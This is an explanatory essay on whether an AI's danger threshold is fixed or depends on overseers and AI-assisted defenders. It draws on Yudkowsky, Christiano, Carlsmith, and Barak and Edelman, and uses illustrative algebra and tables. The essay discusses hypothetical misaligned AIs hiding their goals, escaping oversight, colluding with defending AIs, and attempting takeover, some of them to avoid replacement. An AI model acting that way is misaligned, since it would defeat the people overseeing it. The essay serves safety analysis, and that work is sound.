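# How an AI's danger depends on its overseers and on AI-assisted defenders

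## The claim that an AI's danger depends on its opponents

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a future system could turn against the people who run it and kill or permanently disempower humanity. They disagree about how capable such a system would have to be. Many of the best-known arguments assume a fixed level of capability above which an AI can't go wrong without ending the world. Other researchers think an AI would threaten humanity only if it were far enough ahead of everyone trying to stop it, and those people will have AI of their own. On this view, a system that could have overrun the world of 2020 might fail against a world that had spent ten years using AI nearly as capable to find and fix its weak points.

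Under this second position, the relative view, more kinds of work count as safety work. If the level of capability at which an AI becomes dangerous is fixed, people who build an AI above it depend entirely on that AI not wanting to harm them. If the level can move, better software security, faster detection of attacks and closer checks on AIs also help, because each raises the capability that a hostile AI would need.

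### The basic terms

An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Engineers train a modern AI instead of coding its goals directly. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the system, a little at a time, until its outputs score well on some measure. The system may end up with a goal that merely correlated with high scores during training. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject by Rob Bensinger and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well, which left their descendants with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to food until people invented junk food.

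An *overseer* is a person or an AI that checks what a particular AI does and can correct or stop it. For example, an overseer might be a programmer who reviews an AI's code before it goes live, or a second AI that reads through the first one's actions and raises an alarm. Overseers matter most to people who doubt that training will give an AI the right goals. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers should build and test safeguards that let them change course if they turn out to have made a misaligned model, much as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

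A *defender* is anyone who protects systems or people against a hostile AI or a person using one. A hospital's security staff are defenders whether or not they use AI tools. Defenders who use AI to find flaws, detect attacks or check other AIs are *AI-assisted defenders*. Unlike an overseer, a defender may not know which AI it is dealing with, and may see only that something has broken into the network.

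The *danger threshold* is the capability at which a system could cause an irreversible catastrophe if it tried, whether or not it wants to. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) writes that before an AI crosses this threshold, people are safe because it could not defeat them, and afterwards they are safe only if it chooses not to. He uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for the ability to disempower humanity if one tried, and distinguishes several kinds, depending on whether one AI has it alone or several have it together. He also warns that an AI may cross the threshold without people noticing.

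### The single-shot premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, made the best-known version of the argument from a fixed level. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists about forty points on why artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. He attributes most of the danger to one of those points.

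The argument is that at some level of capability, a misaligned AI kills everybody. Developers therefore cannot learn to align AIs of that level the way engineers normally learn, by running a system, watching it fail and fixing it, because the first bad enough failure leaves nobody to fix it. They have to learn on weaker AIs and hope the lessons carry over. Yudkowsky calls the first time those lessons have to hold the "first critical try". Alignment has to work that time, with methods nobody has used under those conditions.

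He gives two reasons why an AI's good behavior might not carry over as it becomes more capable. A more capable AI has options that the weaker one lacked, so it faces choices that never came up in its training. An AI that understands its own position also has a reason to behave well while it is weak. It really faces the choice of whether to overpower its makers only once it expects to succeed, so no earlier test can include that choice. Bensinger and colleagues make the same point about people, arguing that you can't learn whether somebody would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

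Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he thinks developers get only one try at aligning a powerful AI, and under a deadline. He grants that they can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and he expects that people with a hundred years and unlimited retries would solve the problem. He doesn't ask for perfection either, since he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people. But he estimates that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so a single careful developer gains little by waiting.

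Yudkowsky treats the dangerous level as fixed because he thinks a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest channel to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming power, whatever people did. Bensinger and colleagues try to support this claim by describing a superhuman AI as the equivalent of at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and so do about two hundred years of scientific work each week. They expect it to beat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

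This argument is strong if the AI faces the equivalent of an eleventh-century army. It is much weaker if the AI faces an army from its own century whose equipment is a few years out of date, and the dispute is over which of the two it would face. Yudkowsky's own examples of the dangerous level of ability also depend on the AI's opponents. One is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and hire a person to assemble something deadly. Another is an AI that can build a smarter successor on computers it breaks into. How clever an AI must be to do either depends on how well people have secured those computers and whether anyone checks what strangers order. The argument therefore already assumes defenders of about their present strength.

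### The relative view

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to the list within weeks. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, objects to the picture of one extraordinary AI that arrives in an otherwise ordinary world and immediately wins. He agrees that this would happen if somebody were magically handed such an AI and failed to align it, but he thinks it very unlikely in reality because less extraordinary AIs will come first. By the time any AI can overpower humanity decisively with some wonder technology, he writes, other AIs will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development. The second possibility is an early form of the relative view, in which the strongest AI would have to beat a civilisation that has been using the second-strongest for some time.

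An AI's danger depends on its opponents much as a burglar's depends on a town's locks. Suppose a burglar can open any lock of a common old design in under a minute. He can get into every house in a town where all the doors have that lock, but he can't get into any in a town that replaced its locks last year. His skill is the same in both places, so we couldn't tell from a description of him alone whether he could rob the whole town. He will practise on the new locks while locksmiths design better ones, so a town's safety depends on whether it installs each new design before he masters the last.

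In this comparison, Yudkowsky's single-shot premise is that the burglar's first complete success kills every locksmith. An ordinary town learns from its burglaries, but this one can learn only from the burglar's failures and from break-ins at single houses.

A little algebra makes the disagreement more exact. Let *c* be the capability of the strongest AI, *d* the capability of those opposing it, and *m* the *margin*, the lead that the AI needs in order to win. The AI is dangerous when

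*c* > *d* + *m*.

In the argument from a fixed level, *d* + *m* stays constant while *c* grows, so *c* eventually exceeds it. In the relative view, *d* grows too. Suppose defenders use AI tools that trail the strongest system by a *lag* of *L* years, and capability rises by *g* points a year. The strongest system's lead is then *g* × *L*, and it is dangerous only if *g* × *L* > *m*. If capability grows by ten points a year and the lag is six months, the lead is five points, so the AI is dangerous if it needs a three-point lead to win but not if it needs eight. The condition depends on the growth rate, the lag and the margin, but not on the absolute level of capability.

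No one has such a scale, and real capabilities don't line up on one anyway. The formula still shows what a pessimist has to claim. A pessimist could claim that *c* jumps. Yudkowsky thinks fast gains are likely, and an AI that leaps ahead in a month gets its lead however short the usual lag is. A pessimist could also claim that *d* has a ceiling. If the weakest point in every defense is a human being, and human beings can't be patched, then past some level better tools stop helping and the threshold is fixed again. Yudkowsky says something close to this when he writes that human operators are not secure systems and that confinement can work only on relatively weak AIs. So the relative view could be right for part of AI development and wrong later.

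Christiano gives several reasons to expect neither a jump nor a hidden lead, although he warns that he states most of them without argument. He expects AIs to improve AI the way human researchers do and to get better at it gradually, with no single point at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself" and rapidly pulls ahead. He doubts that an AI could hide its capabilities until the decisive moment, because training rewards impressive results and weeds out systems that hold them back. He therefore expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can build molecular machines. He also expects AIs to be useful for alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous, since they can make small contributions by proposing ideas, spotting problems in them and suggesting repairs long before they double the pace of AI research.

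The point about concealment applies mainly to an AI's abilities, which are hard to hide when training rewards good work. Such training does much less to expose the AI's goals, since a misaligned system can do excellent work for years while waiting for a chance to act on them. On the point about research, Christiano concedes that if people fail to solve alignment, it isn't obvious that AIs will. He claims only that AI speeds up both sides of the race, so rapid self-improvement alone doesn't show that the dangerous side will win.

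He also describes how aligned AIs would reduce the danger without any single heroic act. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly enough that people take it seriously, and use up what he calls the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. This free energy might include insecure computers, easy money and unguarded resources, which are worth much more to the first AI able to take them than they are after others have secured or used them. The free energy argument is the closest his reply comes to explaining how defenders raise the danger threshold.

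### What the two sides share

Christiano accepts the single-shot premise that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He denies a further claim, which he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates with it, that experiments and failures before that try can teach nothing about alignment. Yudkowsky's list allows that weaker systems are informative, so the two disagree about how far a method that works on an AI with no real chance of taking over will keep working on one that has a real chance. Christiano points to deception as something people can study early. Yudkowsky expects fixes found in such toy settings to break in a much smarter system.

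Critics sometimes go further than Christiano. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, present the argument to a general audience. She reads their case as depending on a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and on a sudden leap to that point, which she says they hardly defend. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a sudden leap, and he seems to be right on that narrow point, because even with smooth progress there is a first time that failure would be final. But smooth progress gives people more chances to practice, under conditions closer to the real ones, which may matter a great deal for the odds. Yudkowsky has since added, in *Irretrievability;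 or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), that a scheme in which other AIs stop a rogue one must itself work the first time.

The relative view does not imply that AI is safe. Christiano's reply begins with his points of agreement. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AIs will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that this may look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. He expects the passage from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world to take years rather than decades, and sees a real chance that it takes months. He would have very little hope of humanity keeping control if incredibly powerful misaligned AIs were running on a server farm. Since companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, he doesn't expect commercial failure to force a solution in time. MIRI's research leadership is more pessimistic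 and, according to Bensinger and colleagues, puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon.

Under the relative view, a good outcome is possible but depends on several conditions. A dangerous AI must face opponents able to stop it, and the gap between them must stay small as capabilities grow. Weaker overseers must be able to check a stronger AI, and people must be able to understand what the overseers report. The defending AIs must be trustworthy and must not share the blind spots of the AI they guard against. The tools defenders use can't lag far behind the best AI. A single AI must need a large capability advantage to beat many weaker ones, and defenders must fix weaknesses in computer systems and society before a hostile AI exploits them. Some of these conditions can compensate for others, so defenders can lag further behind if an attacker needs a larger advantage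 to win. But good tools don't help if the AIs using them side with the attacker.

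## Whom an AI must be able to beat to be dangerous

The formula in which an AI becomes dangerous once *c* exceeds *d* + *m* doesn't specify the AI's opponent. The *d* could stand for one tired programmer reviewing code, or for every government, company and aligned AI on Earth. Much of the disagreement about how capable a dangerous AI must be comes from people having different opponents in mind.

### The candidate opponents

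The simplest opponent is a person working alone and without tools. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman point out that a ten-dollar calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, and that chess programs on ordinary laptops reliably beat the best players. Neither ability puts anyone in danger. Words like "human-level" and "superhuman" usually refer to this comparison, which sets the threshold for danger far too low, because the people who defend a bank's network, for example, use tools.

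Humans with ordinary tools are much harder to beat. Even before AI could help, people had offline backups, locked laboratories, computers with no network connection, and armies. Nuclear weapons may be the hardest defense to overcome. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether the United States could use artificial superintelligence (ASI) to dominate China. One reason for doubt is that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and acted. This argument applies only partly to a rogue AI, which has no cities to lose and might run on servers in a dozen countries. But the AI would still need electricity and working chip factories, so a war that wrecked the economy could ruin its plans too.

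The threshold for beating humans who use ordinary tools is high, but it doesn't rise as AI improves. Yudkowsky's examples assume roughly this threshold.

The overseers of a particular deployment may be far weaker than humanity as a whole. A company might assign a few engineers and an automatic monitor to thousands of AI agents. To get past them, an AI has to escape the engineers' notice, work within or around the permissions they have set, and keep the monitor from recognising its actions as bad. If the overseers are careless, even a mediocre AI could do this, but careful overseers who gave a brilliant AI no network connection might still stop it.

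The highest threshold is beating the whole world, including all the AIs it has put to work. It is the only threshold that rises with AI progress, and it is the one the relative view uses.

Finally, one can ask whether all AIs together could beat humanity alone. The threshold for this may be low, and the AIs could pass it while no single one of them comes close to being able to take over. Each new AI that people put in charge of a defense adds to the danger in this comparison, though it reduces the danger in the comparison with the whole world.

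### Escape and takeover

Each opponent has its own *d* and its own *m*, so one AI can be above one threshold and below another. Suppose the overseers of a deployment have a capability of 30 on some scale and an AI needs a lead of 5 to get past them, while the world's defenders are at 80 and an AI needs a lead of 10 to overpower them. An AI at 50 could escape, in the sense of running somewhere its developers can't shut it down, but it couldn't take over. After escaping, it would have to find computers and money while AI-assisted defenders hunted for it.

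The term "first critical try" applies to takeover. Between the two thresholds, people can still learn from failures, for example by catching an AI in the attempt, as Carlsmith notes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*.

How wide this range is depends partly on how an AI would try to take over. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* distinguishes two routes. In the first, an AI gathers power and resources over a long period after human-level systems arrive. In the second, an AI that is superhuman in a few areas such as hacking, but only about as good as a person at long-term planning, attacks during development or soon afterwards, perhaps after an escape. It does so by exploiting weaknesses in existing infrastructure or weapons. The gradual route gives defenders time to notice, but if an attack follows an escape within days, they have only the protection already in place.

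An AI that escaped could gain the capability it lacked by building a smarter successor on hacked computers, as in Yudkowsky's example. Whether it could do this depends on how much computing power it needs. Barak and Edelman observe that if progress comes mostly from more computation and only a little from better algorithms, self-improvement is largely a matter of acquiring resources. The escaped AI would then have to steal a great many machines, which is hard to do quietly. If better software is enough, escape may be the last point at which people can stop it.

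Neither threshold is sharp. Carlsmith remarks that a takeover attempt has some probability of success, so the odds may simply improve from one system to the next, with no moment at which an AI becomes able to win. An AI might act on poor odds if it expects its developers to replace it with a stronger system that has different goals. This would help defenders, who would face a premature attempt and learn from it. An AI that expects its successors to share its goals doesn't have this reason to hurry.

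### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith divides the ability to disempower humanity into four kinds, according to how many AIs it takes and whether they have to act together.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | What must happen for disaster | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | That agent tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI, which he thinks people should aim for |
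| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder to avoid, because people will probably use some AIs to restrain others; blocking coordination could prevent or delay it |
| Short-term correlation | Separate grabs for power within a short period would together disempower humanity | All of them grab power within that period, even with no contact | Harder still, because blocking coordination isn't enough |
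| Long-term correlation | The same, but the grabs can be spread over a long period | All of them grab power at some point in that period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

In this scheme, he roughly treats copies of an AI as one agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. A million copies of a model count as one agent if they all pursue the same future, but as a million agents if each pursues only its own survival. The unilateral kind therefore includes the case where a company's best model, running in huge numbers, turns on everybody at once.

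AIs could also escape human control at around the same time without coordinating, which is a less familiar scenario than a robot uprising. Carlsmith imagines an AI that escapes from a laboratory in one country and spreads across server farms there. Later, another AI does the same in another country without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before they face the second, but if they are a few days apart, people may lose control of both.

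AIs are very unlikely to revolt at the same moment by chance, but they don't need to. A war or natural disaster could improve all of their odds of success at once. One visible revolt could also set off others, since some AIs might expect a share of the winnings and others might fear tighter controls once people catch the rebel.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks that humans could lose control without any AI or group of AIs gaining such an advantage, because competition might gradually favor organisations that leave humans out of their decisions. No AI would have to beat anyone for this to happen, so asking whom an AI can beat would miss this danger.

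Carlsmith's most important step links the first two kinds. Suppose people build an AI, Agent A, so capable that only other powerful AIs, Agents B, C and D, can stop it from taking over. But if B, C and D are strong enough to stop A, all four agents together can probably defeat the people. In preventing a unilateral advantage, people may have created a coordination advantage. Carlsmith expects this to happen through ordinary security needs. People may need a superintelligent defender against a superintelligent hacker, or a second AI to supervise an AI assistant whose actions they can't understand.

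He thinks people will probably end up in this position if AI development continues unabated, and that this is more likely than facing a single AI that could win alone. But some of the restraint could come from AI systems that aren't agents, which answer questions or scan code without pursuing aims in the world, from tools whose workings people can verify, and from humans themselves. In areas where defense takes far fewer resources than attack, people may not need powerful agents at all.

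Even if they do need them, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the agents might have no private channel for making a plan. Carlsmith thinks research on preventing coordination is neglected and expects it to help with AIs that are only somewhat superhuman. He thinks prevention looks difficult with far more capable AIs, whose interactions people can't follow.

Blocking an attack also takes different abilities from launching one. A guard who can hold a door against a burglar can't necessarily take over the town, even with the burglar's help. Likewise, if B, C and D specialize in repairing software, their ability to stop A may be of little use in attacking people.

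### When to count the defending AIs as enemies

Pessimists tend to add up the capability of all the AIs that could turn on humanity and compare it with the capability people would have left without those AIs. By this measure, it hardly matters whether the strongest AI is ahead of its rivals, because the total includes the rivals.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky makes fun of the alternative by inventing a French official in 1929 who denies that France will have only one chance to get its defenses against Germany right. The official proposes getting Russia to invade Germany so that France's enemies cancel each other out. He also argues that improved German capabilities can't suddenly upset the balance of power if they help France too. Yudkowsky replies that a clever plan like this works against the danger but doesn't remove it, just as wings don't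 repeal gravity.

The comparison supports both sides better than he suggests, because an enemy's enemy can save you, but you may then have to deal with that rescuer. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting that broke the German army, though too late to spare France four years of occupation. Afterwards it kept control of eastern Europe.

Whether to count the defending AIs as enemies depends on what people would have left if those AIs failed them. Suppose that strengths add up and a rogue AI has a strength of 60. People contribute 20 to the defense, tools whose results people can verify contribute 30, and AI agents contribute 50, so the defense has 100 and wins. If the agents merely stop working, the defense falls to 50 and loses. With these numbers, the defense fails if more than 80% of the agents' strength goes idle, or if more than 40% changes sides.

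If 20 points move from the agents to the verifiable tools, the tools have 50 and the agents 30. The total is the same, but people and tools alone now have 70, so the defenders win even if all the agents sit idle. They would lose only if more than two thirds of the agents' strength changed sides. Real capabilities don't add up this neatly, but the example shows why Carlsmith's exceptions matter so much. When people can check and run more of the defense themselves, it matters less how they classify the rest.

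Governments face the same problem with their own soldiers, since an army that protects a country from invasion could also stage a coup. Carlsmith points out that some groups of humans already have something like a coordination advantage, at least over individual countries, and asks how much people's calm about this depends on those groups' good values rather than on other things. Soldiers have civilian families and depend on civilians for food and pay. An AI has no family, and copies of one model may be far more alike than soldiers are.

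Not every AI that people rely on should count toward the enemy's total, though. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay observes that millions of people depend on a phone assistant for directions, and nobody worries that the assistants will conspire to send everyone the wrong way. A system people depend on is an enemy only if it can also act against them and has some reason to do so. The usefulness of the total-quantity measure therefore depends on a separate question, whether defending AIs would have such a reason.

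### Out-planning people who have AI tools

Barak and Edelman give the most developed argument for comparing a rogue AI with humans and their AIs. They write that to take over, a misaligned AI must be more powerful than future humanity, which will have AI help. They compare a firm whose human chief executive employs AI engineers and advisers with one where AI does everything, including setting the strategy, and doubt that the second firm would have much of an edge.

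Their case depends on a distinction between short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software, and long-term goals, such as carrying out a ten-year company strategy. People can judge a bridge design or a piece of software when it is finished, but they can't judge the strategy with confidence until it has played out. Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals, which they think can't, by design, set out to conquer the world. They accept that someone might build an AI with long-term goals and that it would process information far better than a person, but they argue that this advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, because the world is chaotic. Powerful weather models beat simple rules over days or weeks, but over longer periods nothing beats the average for the season.

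Barak and Edelman take test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations as a sign that long-range decision-making depends less on raw mental ability than medicine does. Doctors scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6.

The evidence is thin, because boards and voters choose leaders for many other qualities, and an executive's success may depend on abilities the test missed. Paul Christiano made a similar criticism in the comments, and Edelman, posting as benedelman, agreed that this might be the weakest point in the article. He added that even if smarter executives perform better, good short-term AI advisers might make up the difference.

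Chess is a more awkward example for Barak and Edelman, who mention it in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human paired with a program could consistently beat programs playing alone. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since much stronger programs appeared, presumably because the humans would add nothing. If strategy turned out like chess, humans with AI tools would do no better than the tools alone. Barak and Edelman reply that chess is a closed game, and that planning long chains of moves and countermoves is much less useful in a world nobody can predict.

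A commenter in the discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* thinks this misapplies chaos theory. Weather settles into a stable long-run pattern, but wealth and technology have kept growing, so an AI that is slightly better at accumulating them could compound its lead. The commenter also suspects that people in a cyberwar would struggle to give short-term AIs the right goals, since it is hard to define what counts as preventing a hack. That objection is weaker for attack, because anyone can test whether a piece of code breaks in.

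One part of the argument is also weaker now. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, had worked mainly in games. They expected the training signal from reinforcement learning to fade as tasks grew longer. Developers have since used it to train language models on long tasks, so it is less safe to assume that the most useful AIs will have only short-term goals. Even without that assumption, a dangerous AI would have to beat humans with AI help, because humans will have some AI help however developers train AIs.

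Societies deal with bad actors by preventing their crimes, deterring them with punishment, and raising people with decent values. Barak and Edelman think AI safety research has concentrated on the equivalent of good upbringing because it assumes that future AIs will be too powerful for the other two methods. They conclude from their comparison that people with short-term AIs might instead write far more software with a mathematical proof that it is secure, which would also protect them against human criminals.

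Christiano answered that they greatly underestimate how difficult deterrence and prevention would be. If AIs are superhuman at even short tasks, he argued, people will come to rely on AIs to contain other AIs, and if alignment problems are widespread, the AIs defending humanity may join in disempowering it. He thought this quite different from deterring human criminals, because AIs that don't care whether people flourish would be doing almost all the work.

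Edelman asked whether Christiano was assuming that these defenders have goals that are long-term and would lead them to cooperate against people. Without such goals, they would have no reason to conspire. He also asked why an AI that plans no better than a person would be more likely to conquer the world than an ambitious human with the same short-term tools. He wrote that coordination and mutually assured destruction might restrain either of them "so long as the AI isn't significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries."

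That condition is the relative view with deterrence added to the defenders' side. Deterrence requires someone who can carry out the threat. If people keep that power in their own hands, or in systems they can verify, they can threaten a rogue AI even when they don't trust their other AIs. If they hand it to AI agents, an AI planning a takeover has to account only for what those agents will do. Christiano agreed that a deliberate effort to rely on narrow systems, and on work that is easier for people to check than to produce, could significantly delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely.

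## How better defenders would raise the danger threshold

Better defenders might keep the danger threshold above the strongest AI's capability permanently, or only for a while, as Christiano expects. The inequality *c* > *d* + *m* allows both, and the outcome depends on how the defenders' capability grows as AI improves. The numbers below are illustrative and use an invented scale on which people without AI have a capability of 100 and an AI needs a lead of 20 to win.

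### A constant gap and a constant share

If defenders always trail the strongest AI by 15 points, the AI can never win, because it needs a lead of more than 20. When the AI is at 200, the defenders are at 185 and the threshold is 205. When it reaches 1,000, the threshold is 1,005. If the gap is 25 points instead, the AI can win as soon as it passes 120. The best defensive tools are then only at 95, worse than people without any tools, so they don't raise the threshold.

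The gap is the growth rate times the lag, so keeping it constant is hard when growth speeds up. If capability starts growing three times as fast, defenders who trailed by six months have to cut their lag to two months.

Defenders might instead capture only part of what AI adds to human ability, perhaps because people still have to do some of the work. Let *h* be the human level and *s* the share that defenders capture. Then

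*d* = *h* + *s*(*c* − *h*).

Putting this into the inequality gives (1 − *s*)(*c* − *h*) > *m*, so the AI is dangerous when

*c* > *h* + *m*/(1 − *s*).

The table illustrates this with *h* = 100 and *m* = 20. The last two columns show how long an AI starting at 100 takes to reach the threshold, under two assumptions about growth.

| Share captured | Danger threshold | Time at 10 points a year | Time if capability doubles each year |
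|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2 years | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 140 | 4 years | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 300 | 20 years | 19 months |

For any share below 1, the threshold is finite, and an AI that keeps improving will eventually cross it. Christiano's "not indefinitely" describes this case. The threshold rises faster as the share approaches 1. Raising the share from 0 to 0.5 adds 20 points to the threshold, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 200. Defenders who already use AI for most jobs therefore gain the most by finding the few where they still don't. But if capability grows fast enough, even a share of 0.9 delays the crossing by only sixteen months compared with no AI help.

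### Using up the free energy

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano offers his idea of free energy as an alternative to a *pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's term for a single drastic action, taken with the help of a powerful AI, that ends most of the danger. One example would be to stop everybody else from getting powerful computers. Christiano objects that a company strong enough to do that could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would see it as a threat to their existence and respond more forcefully than Yudkowsky allows.

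Suppose an AI has just escaped and needs computing power. If ten million machines run software with the same unrepaired hole, it can take them over in a night. If aligned AIs have already repaired most of them, it has to rent computers, and thousands of other AIs already do the jobs that could earn it the money. This slows the escaped AI even if no defender finds it. In the inequality, using up free energy in this way mainly raises *m*, because an AI that can't grow easily after an escape needs a larger lead before it starts.

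Carlsmith agrees that ordinary competition from well-behaved AIs would make it harder for a rogue AI to gain money and influence quickly, but he doubts that safety efforts should concentrate there. In his essay on "AI for AI safety", he gives more direct ways to strengthen defenders. AIs could write software with mathematical proofs of its security, watch for rogue AIs, and detect attempts to manipulate people. Against engineered diseases, they could help develop cheap rapid tests, better protective equipment and faster vaccines. They might also help governments strike agreements by finding deals that both sides prefer and designing ways to verify them.

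Better defensive technology doesn't always favor defenders, though. The *offense-defense balance* is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given level of defensive spending, and a new tool may leave it unchanged. Body armor, for instance, protects attacking soldiers as well as defending ones. *You don’t understand the offense defense balance pt 1* criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety mostly requires developing defensive technologies faster. The essay grants that faster development will do some good, but argues that innovation alone will shift the balance toward defenders less often than enthusiasts think.

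### Copying the attacker's strategy

Christiano had earlier examined a more ambitious assumption, the strategy-stealing assumption, under which defenders could do more than get in the attacker's way. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move and then follow the same method as if they were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a sure way to win.

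*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) discusses the idea that whatever method a hostile AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with aligned AIs and similar resources could use a matching method and gain about as much. On this assumption, if hostile AIs started with 5% of the world's resources, people would hold the other 95%, enough for nineteen groups with the same resources as the hostile AIs. Each group could copy the AIs' best method, so hostile AIs should end up with roughly 5% of the influence, even if people had no better plan of their own.

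The assumption requires AIs that are both aligned and about as capable as the hostile ones, which corresponds to a share close to 1 in the formula. It also requires people to use those AIs well. In the discussion of the essay, Christiano worried about people handing their resources to a misaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. He also granted that people who care less about the distant future than a hostile AI does would lose some ground to it, though he expected this loss to happen once rather than compound.

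One objection was that an AI which respects its users' wishes also acts on their mistakes. A hostile AI may have a plan too subtle for any person to understand, and people won't approve their own AI copying it. An AI that went ahead without their understanding would compete better, but its users would have given up some control over it. Christiano answered that a user could simply want the AI to gather resources and leave the user in charge of them. The AI could then choose its own methods. This answer seems right if the AI knows what its users would want after careful thought. But then people depend on the AI's judgment about their wishes, which requires more trust than asking it to find bugs in a program.

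### Openings that aligned AIs would leave

Some free energy may be available only to an unscrupulous AI. One commenter on Christiano's list, who had drawn the opposite conclusion from the strategy-stealing essay, gave three reasons why aligned AIs would not use it.

People might not trust even a seemingly aligned AI enough to let it take charge of their nuclear weapons, break into an enemy's weapons systems, or redesign itself. An AI that has escaped control would not need anyone's permission to try these things.

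The defense might also break laws, offend public opinion, or need the consent of too many governments. The commenter imagines a case where the only protection against self-replicating machines that spread by consuming whatever they touch is to release other self-replicating machines into the wild. The commenter doubts that people would ever do this, because the defensive machines would harm wildlife and cross borders.

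Finally, the attacker might want something that no defender wants, such as to strip the oxygen from the atmosphere. Defenders would gain nothing by copying its strategy. They would have to stop the attack, which may be much harder or much easier than carrying it out, and a hostile AI would choose whichever form of attack was hardest to defend against.

These reasons suggest that no single value of *s* applies to the whole world. Suppose defenders capture 0.9 of AI's advance in software security but only 0.5 in protection against disease. With the earlier numbers, the threshold would be 300 for software security alone and 140 for disease alone. The threshold for the whole world is 140, because the AI can attack where the defense is weakest. Averaging the two shares would give a threshold of about 167, which overstates how safe people are.

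Another commenter concluded that AI might radically speed up research without making people much less vulnerable, if nobody is willing to close the remaining openings. Capabilities could then grow smoothly while a catastrophe still came suddenly. This is a direct answer to Christiano's claim that earlier AIs would change the world before any AI could overpower it.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, takes the pessimistic side of this dispute. He argues that good AIs would fail to defend against out-of-control ones in many scenarios, because attack is easier than defense in some areas and people wouldn't trust good AIs enough. He thinks better computer security, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve the problem, which leaves extreme options such as forcibly preventing anyone from building artificial general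 intelligence, or having friendly AIs defend the world without accepting human correction.

Some of these obstacles could shrink as the danger became clear. Governments do things in wartime that they would not consider in peacetime, and a frightening failure by a weak AI might change what voters accept. But Christiano's own estimates give this hope only limited support. In 2019 he thought humanity had about even odds of rising to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence.

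An out-of-control AI would also have handicaps. Max Ra, replying to a list of such an AI's advantages that included theft, lies and not having to coordinate many people, said the human environment would be hostile to it. People own the buildings, run the power stations and can unplug machines. This helps less the more of that work people have already handed over to AI.

### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

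Carlsmith describes the problem in terms of two rising levels of capability. The *capability frontier* is the most capable AI that a developer has built. The *safety range* is the highest level of capability that the developer can build without losing control. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range.

The safety range differs from the danger threshold because it also takes an AI's motives into account. A developer that could reliably give its AIs good goals could safely build one far above the threshold.

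Each line has a feedback loop that can push it up. In the capabilities loop, AIs do AI research, which produces more capable AIs, which do better research. In the safety loop, people use AIs they can safely run to improve alignment research, measure risks better and slow development when necessary, which lets them safely use more capable AIs. Carlsmith argues that the safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. He expects the safety loop to fall behind if AIs do most of the capabilities research while people do safety research by hand, at least if alignment is fairly hard and nobody slows down much.

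He uses *sweet spot* for the period when AIs can radically improve safety but, given people's countermeasures, can't yet disempower humanity. If AIs become that useful at 110 on the invented scale, the sweet spot runs from 110 to 120 when defenders have captured none of AI's advance, to 140 when their share is 0.5, and to 300 when it is 0.9. But if AIs become that useful only at 130, there is no sweet spot at a share of zero, because they become dangerous first, at 120.

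A wide sweet spot depends on defenders who already use AI well, but they will do most of their learning inside the sweet spot, so defenders who start late may pass through it before they have widened it. Carlsmith therefore suggests that if people can hold back AI development only for a limited time, they should do it in the sweet spot, when each extra month gives capable AIs another month to work on safety. He admits that a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment deserves suspicion. Earlier restraint might also make later restraint easier, because governments would have practiced.

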